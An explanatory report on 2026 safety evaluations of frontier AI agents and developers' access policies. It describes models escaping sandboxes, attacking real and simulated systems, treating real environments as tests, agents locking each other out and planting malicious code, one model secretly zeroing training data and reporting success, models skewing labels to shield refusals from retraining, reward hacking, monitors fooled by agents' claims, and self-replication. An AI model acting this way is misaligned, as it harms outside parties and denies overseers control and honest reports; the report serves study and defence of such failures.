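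### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. It makes test results a less reliable guide to behaviour in real work, because the model may act differently when it thinks the situation is artificial.

Recent Claude models often mention the possibility. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that in Siren, Anthropic's test with a deliberately weakened sandbox, the four newest models raised it in 43% to 67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 the highest. The two older models, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, raised it in 29% and 36%.

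In its wider assessment, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

The newest models misused what they found outside the sandbox in at most 1.6% of Siren scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers cannot tell whether the newest models were cautious because of their training or because they suspected a test. If they suspected a test, they may behave worse in real use.

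The models' stated suspicion that they were being tested is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Even Sonnet 5.5 stated none in a third of its scenarios, and if all the misuse had occurred in that third, the rate there would still have been under 5%. But counts of stated suspicion would miss any cases where a model suspected a test without saying so.

The incidents also point to the opposite problem. Mythos 5 and the research model treated the real internet as a test, and the mistake made them more willing to do harm. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, its newest models at the time, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, also took severely harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the results may make them look more dangerous than they would be in real work, but the same habit is dangerous when a model mistakes a real system for a simulation.

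Training may encourage the mistake. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use imitation websites and applications, so a model that is unsure whether its environment is real may have learned to assume it isn't. Anthropic found training runs in which Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions this way. In one, it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. Such cases made up about 0.025% of its training runs and became less common as training continued.

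Making tests more realistic should help, but it can also be dangerous. AISI's agents could reach real people because the test gave them access to the real internet. A sealed imitation of the internet is safer, but a capable model is more likely to notice that it is fake.

### How far the incidents apply to ordinary work

Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the agent to carry out a cyberattack. The tests were designed to involve such attacks. Anthropic also expects more incidents in these tests than elsewhere because they reward persistence and unusual solutions, and developers run them many thousands of times.

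The models also ran without the safeguards that protect most customers. Anthropic later checked how those safeguards would have handled the three incidents it studied closely. Fable 5's classifiers would have stopped all three almost immediately, because the instructions openly described an attack exercise. Even when the classifiers were given only the agents' actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns, and a single flag can end a session.

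Claude Code's auto mode did less well. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked too much like a normal security exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow. In a limited set of replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get around a block and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block.

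The monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the event would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because it too accepted the agent's repeated claim that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. A reviewer who relies on an agent's own account can therefore repeat the agent's mistakes.

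Those results support Anthropic's view that customers with all the safeguards face less risk than the incidents suggest. They are less reassuring for partners who use Mythos 5 without its cyber classifiers. Some of the conditions behind the incidents are also common in ordinary jobs, where a server may go down mid-task, the instructions may not specify which systems are off limits, and an agent may work unsupervised for hours. In Anthropic's simulations of everyday software work, which did not mention hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get outside its sandbox in about 60% of runs where the task could not be finished inside it.

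## Do newer models overstep less when nobody asks them to?

The newest Claude models overstep less than Mythos 5 in most tests, but the improvement from release to release has been uneven. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried to leave its sandbox even more often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulations of everyday software work. For OpenAI's models, the company's own tests and the UK government's gave opposite results.

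### Eight Claude models on tasks they could not finish

After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic built simulations to see what its models do when they cannot finish a task within the task's limits. An AI auditor set up each scene and responded to the agent's actions, none of which reached a real system.

One simulation was a capture-the-flag exercise on a realistic mock internet. The agent could solve it only by going outside the stated limits. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the agent faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a doctored software package, deceived a person or broke into someone else's system. Each percentage comes from 150 runs.

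The other simulation gave the agent ordinary jobs in software engineering, data engineering, machine learning and server management that it could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Anthropic counted the runs in which the agent made a concrete attempt to cross it.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary work |
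|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In ordinary work, the Opus models overstepped less with every release, and the rate fell from 56% to 15%. They did not improve as steadily in the security exercise, where the rate rose from 22% to 39% between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 was still above Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 also had a higher rate than Opus 4.6, at 33% against 21%. If those two models were equally prone to harm, a gap that wide would appear only about 2% of the time. Some of the gap may reflect ability, because the test can count a malicious package only if the model is able to plant one.

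The rank correlation between the two tests is exactly zero, where 1 would mean they ranked the models in the same order and −1 in reverse order. Eight models are too few to prove that the two tendencies are unrelated, but a good result on one test is a poor reason to skip the other. Mythos 5.1 had the best result in ordinary work and the third-worst in the security exercise. One plausible reason for the difference is that a security exercise involves attacking something, so the agent has to judge which targets are allowed, whereas a data-engineering job gives it no reason to attack anything.

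In its commentary, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's own figures, at 70%. Mythos 5 stands out only in the security exercise, where its rate was more than twice that of any other model.

Mythos 5 scored 82% and 59% on the two tests, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, scored 33% and 0%. Few of the differences in the table are larger, even though 5.1 is numbered as a small update. Limits that a company had set for one of these models would have been wrong for the other.

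### What the simulated rates can support

The percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. To use invented frequencies, a 33% rate would mean one severely harmful run in about 3,000 jobs if one job in 1,000 combined the two, or one in about 60 if one job in 20 did.

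Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates, but still inexact. The auditor adapts to each agent, so the models did not all face the same situations, and Anthropic has reservations about using the results for a detailed ranking. The gap between Mythos 5 and the rest in the security exercise is large enough to hold despite these differences, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are two points apart, which is too close to rank them reliably.

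A harder problem is that the models often correctly judged that the scene was fake. In 76% of its severely harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. It never did severe harm while writing that both were real. Some of these conclusions were reasonable, because a language model writes the auditor's messages from "people" and they can sound machine-written.

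According to Anthropic, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better for two reasons. They concluded less often that the scenario was simulated, and when they did, they were less likely to do severe harm. The second change is more reassuring because it does not depend on the model correctly guessing whether the scenario is real.

Anthropic also replayed three of the real incidents from just before a harmful step, using nine models, including the internal research model. Mythos 5.1 held back in about 75% to 85% of attempts on each of the three transcripts. Opus 5 was much less consistent. It always held back at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its malicious package, and about half the time when it took over from Opus 4.7. But it almost never held back where the research model had started targeting its original target's neighbours. The much older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back there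 about 85% of the time.

Each model had to continue somebody else's behaviour for only one turn, so this comparison is weak evidence of whether the model would have got into that position by itself.

### Biased reasoning from release to release

Anthropic separately measured biased reasoning, one of the two faults it blames for the incidents. It wrote 12 scenarios to elicit biased reasoning, such as a narrow task that tempts the agent to attack machines outside the permitted network. It ran each scenario five times per model, and a grading model scored each run from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). An agent might get a high score for arguing that publishing a package "isn't really" an attack.

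| Models | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | about 5 to 7 | up to about 5.9 |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | 5 | about 4.5 to 4.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 1 | about 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 4 | about 4 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | about 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 | about 1.6 |

Newer models have generally overstepped less, except that Mythos 5 scored worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic points out that it was not tracking overstepping when it trained the models.

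Mythos 5's reasoning scored better than Opus 4.6's on this scale, but Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of the security exercises, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6. Biased reasoning therefore can't fully explain the difference. Mythos 5 may have been more willing to act on a bad argument, or better able to, but the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Three agents with conflicting instructions

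Mythos 5 looks much better in a test of how agents treat one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment based on something the company had seen in real use. Three agents running on the same model each had to convert one shared program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model and observed each run for four hours.

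The agents' original job was routine programming, and nobody had mentioned attacks or security. With every model tested, they soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them, and they retaliated. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' work, and passed off malicious code as another agent's. Anthropic describes some of what they wrote as self-replicating malware, but it reports no case of an agent copying a model.

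The models differed more in how the conflict ended. Mythos 5's agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, meaning that all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter some other way. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent shut the others out or the conflict never ended. In many of the runs that reached a truce, the agents worked out that the others simply had different instructions. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

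The 98% figure describes only the ending. Anthropic found that the strongest models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, often locked the other agents out before making peace with them. It concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily more cooperative and can use force sooner. On a company's live system, even a temporary lockout could interrupt other people's work.

Even after a truce, the agents did not always go back to what their users wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5's agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers gave up their own users' instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but favour it. A person could have settled the question in one sentence if asked at the start.

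Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. When Anthropic had agents share a job queue with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117.

### OpenAI's models, measured twice

The UK's AISI ran its own simulation on three OpenAI models with the developer's cyber classifiers switched off. It measured how often an agent carried out a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) against targets outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

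Those percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with Astra completing 14 attacks and Sol three. If so, chance probably doesn't explain the rise from Sol to Astra, but it could explain the rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol.

The rates count completed attacks, so they mix willingness with ability. Astra is much more able than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test in which Astra broke into a well-defended practice network in every completed run and Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, also succeeded every time, but that test did not measure overstepping. Ability is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged more often in unsanctioned attack activity generally, including inventing identities to deceive developers and posting from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

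AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Unlike the older models, which never asked for permission, Astra did ask, often before attacking. Asking is useful only if a person answers, and here an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated.

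OpenAI reports the opposite trend. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says it violates security and safety restrictions less often. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket objects that the launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card included them.

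Both sets of results could be correct. Mythos 5.1 had rates of 33% and 0% on two tests by the same developer, so a similar split between two organisations' tests would not be surprising. Given OpenAI's result, Astra probably respects a clearly marked target better than Sol did, but AISI's result makes it unsafe to assume that this carries over to a long task with an open network. AISI's main reservation about its result is that Astra may have noticed that the scenario was simulated.

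A milder kind of overstepping showed no clear trend. AISI measured how often models cheated in its security tests by taking shortcuts or breaking the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for Sol. Differences that small could easily be chance. Two Claude models cheated somewhat less, Opus 4.7 in 9.1% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

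### The same scenarios across six developers

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in simulated jobs. Two of the scenarios are useful to compare because one tests overstepping and the other tests whether a model goes along with a harmful request.

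In the overstepping scenario, the agent works in an AI laboratory and has objected to a training run that would strip a model of some capacity for introspection. Its team has overruled the objection and scheduled the run. The agent can carry on, refuse, or interfere. In the other scenario, a founder who is winding up his company asks the agent to tidy away records of a suspicious payment to himself.

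The table gives the number of runs out of 20 in which each model interfered with the training run or altered the founder's records.

| Model | Interfered and told the team | Interfered secretly | Altered the founder's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
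| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10 | 1 | 17 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the outlier. In one run, it replaced the data needed for training with zeros, let the training finish without any effect and reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly. It said the scene might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It interfered secretly at roughly the same rate whether or not it said so.

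Sonnet 4.6 overrode its team in 11 runs but never altered the founder's records, while Grok 4.3 rarely overrode anyone but altered the records almost every time. Making a model more obedient could reduce overrides but might also make it alter records more often.

GPT-5.5 failed in both ways in the founder scenario. It helped to hide the payment in some runs, and in another it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. The motive was decent, but the agent was acting on private information and could have been wrong about the founder. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models both call for refusing in such a case rather than intervening without permission.

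Open interference fell from 13 runs with Opus 4.6 to 2 with Opus 4.7, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other changes between successive Opus and GPT releases in that column are small enough to be chance. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on 20 runs, especially since they developed this scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with a low rate here may interfere more often in a different version of the scenario.

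They also found a kind of overstepping that affects oversight. They asked models to label transcripts in which a Claude agent had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt also told the models that transcripts with this label would be used to train away such refusals. When the models could choose only between two labels, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong one in 62% of cases, Opus 4.7 in 83%, Opus 4.8 in 74%, Mythos Preview in 86% and GPT-5.5 in 11%.

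The stated consequence clearly influenced the answers. When the researchers reversed it, so that the wrong label would train the refusals away, Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 3% and Mythos Preview's to 17%. The gap between developers is weaker evidence, because the refusals concerned issues that Claude models tend to give weight to, such as mass surveillance.

Under a stricter definition of compliance, the Claude models' error rates fell to between 7% and 23%, partly because several of them declined to label at all, which is legitimate. But companies use models to review other models' work, and it is hard to notice when a reviewer skews its verdict to get a particular outcome.

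### Can cheating in training explain it?

The leading explanation for these behaviours starts with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards good results. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

If a task forbids restarting a program but the scoring checks only the final file, a model that restarts the program and gets the file right earns full marks. Training then makes the model more likely to restart the program next time. Anthropic found that in roughly 1% of Mythos 5's training runs, the model argued that the tests would not check what it was doing. This was the most common form of biased reasoning in training, accounting for 42% of the runs the company flagged.

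A model that learns to cheat at a task may also learn something broader, roughly to treat limits as obstacles to a good score. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, followed up a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that discovered how to cheat at coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations.

The most direct test so far is *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). They trained an Opus-class model on 80 of Anthropic's real training tasks that they knew a model could cheat at, and ran the same attack simulations before and after this training. The model never made an unauthorised attack before the training, but afterwards it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' simulated systems to get hold of an answer key.

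Anthropic then compared this variant with its production models in a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The agent got a security exercise that it could not solve honestly and was told explicitly that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count. The attack was deliberately easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill. The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, with an interval from about 26% to 52%. All eight production models in the earlier table, including Mythos 5, scored 0%. The interval is consistent with about 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 7%.

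The experiment is good evidence that cheating can cause this behaviour, because the variant differed from the original model only in its extra training. It is weaker evidence that cheating caused the real incidents, since the variant's extra training had a high concentration of flawed tasks, which Anthropic tries to keep out of normal training.

In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. In April, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty, including some that allowed cheating. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks, which then stayed in use longer than they should have.

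### What the explanation leaves open

Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave the sandbox, and that removing flawed tasks helped the newer ones. It also says cheating is not the only cause of the incidents, and it could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

Mythos 5 behaved differently from the variant that learned to cheat. The variant attacked outside systems even after describing them as real, while Mythos 5 did severe harm in the simulations only when it had written that something about the scene was fake. It also never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. The explanation seems to fit the OpenAI agents better, since METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

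The training records are also inconclusive. Mild biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 3% of runs late in training for all five models that Anthropic checked, including the well-behaved Mythos 5.1. It did not clearly become more common during training in any of them, as it should have if the tasks had consistently rewarded it.

Anthropic also counted how often models excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was only simulated. In the tasks where this occurred, Mythos 5's rate was 0.65% early in training, by far the highest of the models checked, but fell to 0.14% by the end. Opus 5 finished higher, at 0.21%, but behaved much better than Mythos 5 in the security exercise.

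Part of the difference is probably due to Anthropic leaving some practice tasks out of Mythos 5's training, since the version later trained on a wider set of them showed less biased reasoning. But that comparison covers only reasoning, and Mythos 5 already scored better on it than older models that did far less harm.

A developer could also miss the effects of cheating before a release. Qi and colleagues report that their variant attacked only when there was a score to gain, and appeared well behaved when a test had no obvious scoring or offered no reward for misbehaving. They also report that ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of a problem.

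## How do developers decide what access a new model gets?

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company expects a model to need stronger safeguards. The thresholds mostly concern rare, catastrophic harms. Decisions about everyday access, such as who may use a model without its cyber classifiers, appear in release announcements and system cards. The user's own settings determine the rest.

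### The thresholds in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and contains four thresholds.

| Threshold | What meets it | Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, bug bounties and security controls |
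| New chemical or biological weapons | The model can replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same protections, applied to more kinds of request |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The model could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | A published account of the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Automated research | The model can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI research by AI doubles the pace of progress | Logs of all critical development work, stronger security and alignment tests |

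The threshold for misaligned AI depends on a model's access as well as its ability. It applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that can reach sensitive assets, so a company could cause a model to meet the threshold by giving the model more access.

None of the four thresholds concerns hacking, although Anthropic restricts hacking in practice through Fable's classifiers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, includes cybersecurity as one of its three "Tracked Categories", along with biological and chemical abilities and AI self-improvement. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must secure a model at the High level before releasing it, and a model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development.

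Anthropic's thresholds used to be a firm rule. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model's abilities were well short of every threshold or the stricter safeguards were already in place. A February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it now declines to commit to alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

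The policy still firmly commits Anthropic to delay in two narrow cases, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The company must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It must then delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. The company says it may also pause in other circumstances, but the policy does not require it to.

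Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, make the final decision. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can appoint four of the seven directors, only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026) that founders and employees could together neutralise the trust in a dispute over delaying a release. Dissolving the trust would require approval from all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders.

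Anthropic analyses risk less often than it releases models. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis in between if it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. A new release that is no more capable but oversteps more often would not meet that condition. The condition for models used internally is broader because it is based on higher risk rather than greater capability.

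### A threshold that Anthropic met on a forecast

The threshold for automated research shows how much judgement these policies require. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of normal progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a doubled pace brings an 81-fold one instead of 18-fold. The company's baseline is the fastest pace it has observed over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

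On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

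The blogger thezvi disputes the system card's judgement, citing METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index of ability has risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The estimate is uncertain enough to fit either view.

The difference affects whether Anthropic must get an outside review of its Risk Report. A review is required if the report covers a model over the threshold and the public version leaves out important evidence. A decision based on future models does not clearly put any current model over the threshold, so the requirement may not apply yet.

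In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 fell short of an earlier version of this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed it was already getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for a clear result.

### How self-replication dropped out of the thresholds

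Both companies once treated self-replication as a reason for stricter controls.

| Date | Company | Treatment of self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | A trigger for stricter safeguards |
| Late 2023 | OpenAI | Part of a tracked category, model autonomy |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A checkpoint that prompts more testing |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | A research category |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Absent from the thresholds, by Palisade's account |
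| July 2026 | Anthropic | In none of the four thresholds |

The companies' documents support most of this history. Anthropic confirms in its policy changelog that, under the 2023 version, reaching a set level of "autonomous replication and adaption" automatically triggered stronger safeguards for a model. From October 2024, reaching that level instead led to further tests and faster preparation of stronger safeguards.

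Anthropic said it had set the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By 2024, it believed that replication at the levels it had first considered did not call for the stricter ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards. The changelog gives no separate reason for the later removal, which came when Anthropic completely rewrote the policy.

Replication stopped being an automatic trigger for ASL-3 in 2024, and the checkpoint was removed afterwards. Air and colleagues slightly misplace the change when they write that the rewrite dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

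OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The 2025 version made autonomous replication a research category, a label OpenAI uses for risks it does not yet understand well or cannot yet test properly. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents these categories as a way to keep up with emerging abilities. Air and colleagues point out that replication therefore no longer delays a release.

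The companies' reasons were stronger at the time they gave them, because no published test had yet shown an AI model breaking into a machine and copying itself there. Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect in February 2026, the same month it released Opus 4.6, which later installed a working copy in 81% of Palisade's runs without a refusal.

A model that can replicate may still fall under other parts of the policies. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI includes the capacity to work autonomously towards a goal, and OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for loss of control. A model that spreads by breaking into machines also needs skills that OpenAI tracks under cybersecurity, but a test of hacking alone would have missed the Opus models' improvement at copying.

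Protecting a model's weights makes it harder for the model to copy itself, but doesn't stop it from installing a different model. Palisade's Claude agents installed a Qwen model that anyone can download.

### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic divides access mainly by releasing one model under two names, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model's hacking ability could cause serious damage without safeguards, so only a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers got the Mythos version.

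Anthropic has widened access to its Mythos models. Mythos 5 first went to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic runs with the US government. In the month of the launch, the programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. By November, any organisation with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

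Business customers outside the verification programme can get limited access to Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for weaknesses. They can use the model for this defensive job, but they can't direct it as an agent at other targets.

Anthropic chose cautious settings for Fable 5's classifiers so that it could release the model sooner. It accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block harmless requests, and estimated that they would be triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. For Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking, but it began letting all users look for weaknesses in source code.

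Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the earlier blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The drop alone does not show this, because it could come from fewer false alarms or from a larger number of dangerous requests getting through.

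Offering one model under two names mainly addresses misuse. Checking an applicant's identity and purpose makes it less likely that a criminal gets Mythos, but it does not change how the model behaves when an honest security team gives it a long task. In August, Anthropic said it was preparing separate working practices for organisations that use Mythos 5, similar to those for outside testers.

Anthropic tested three versions of Mythos in more than 1,800 scenarios, with files or credentials placed outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used them in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A security team that moved from Mythos 5 to 5.2 kept the same kind of access but got a model that overstepped much less in this test. The results are weaker evidence of improvement than they appear, because Mythos 5.2 suspected more often that it was being tested.

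OpenAI divides access in a similar way. By June, it gave unrestricted use of its cyber models only to vetted researchers, governments and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the still-unreleased Astra.

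OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Two days later, it began releasing the model in stages, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. A staged release gives the company some time to notice problems while few people have the model, but it is less likely to reveal rare behaviour, which may take many thousands of runs to appear.

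### Limits inside the company

A developer's own staff use a new model before anyone else, often with fewer safeguards and more valuable access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use. An agent inside an AI company may be able to change how the next model is trained or alter the evidence about its safety.

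Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally and again before releasing them. It puts its most autonomous internal agents in sandboxes or has classifiers check their actions, and an automated reviewer examines changes to infrastructure code. It has also cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

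Security tests were the main gap in this system. Anthropic usually checked only a sample of test transcripts afterward and relied largely on each test environment being configured correctly. After the break-ins of 2026, it paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then added a classifier to detect agents that probe their surroundings aggressively, try to escape or unexpectedly reach the internet. When the classifier detects this behavior, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

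A model that loses rewards whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor, so before using the same idea in training, Anthropic modified the classifier to reduce that incentive. It paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks while it made the change, and some were still paused at the end of August, awaiting manual review.

Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow its new rules. Under these rules, the sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation. Before the real test, they also let the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside another sandbox. They confirm that the task is solvable, state which targets and actions are allowed, and run a monitor that can stop the agent.

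One rule is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording applies whether or not the connection is open. If the second is false, an agent may conclude that the internet it has found is simulated.

OpenAI has tightened its internal controls too. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cites the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons, and promises stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the changes cover sandboxes, network access and permissions across OpenAI's research systems.

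### Decisions that depended on behaviour

The thresholds are mainly based on what a model can do, but some of the largest decisions of 2026 depended on how models behaved. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

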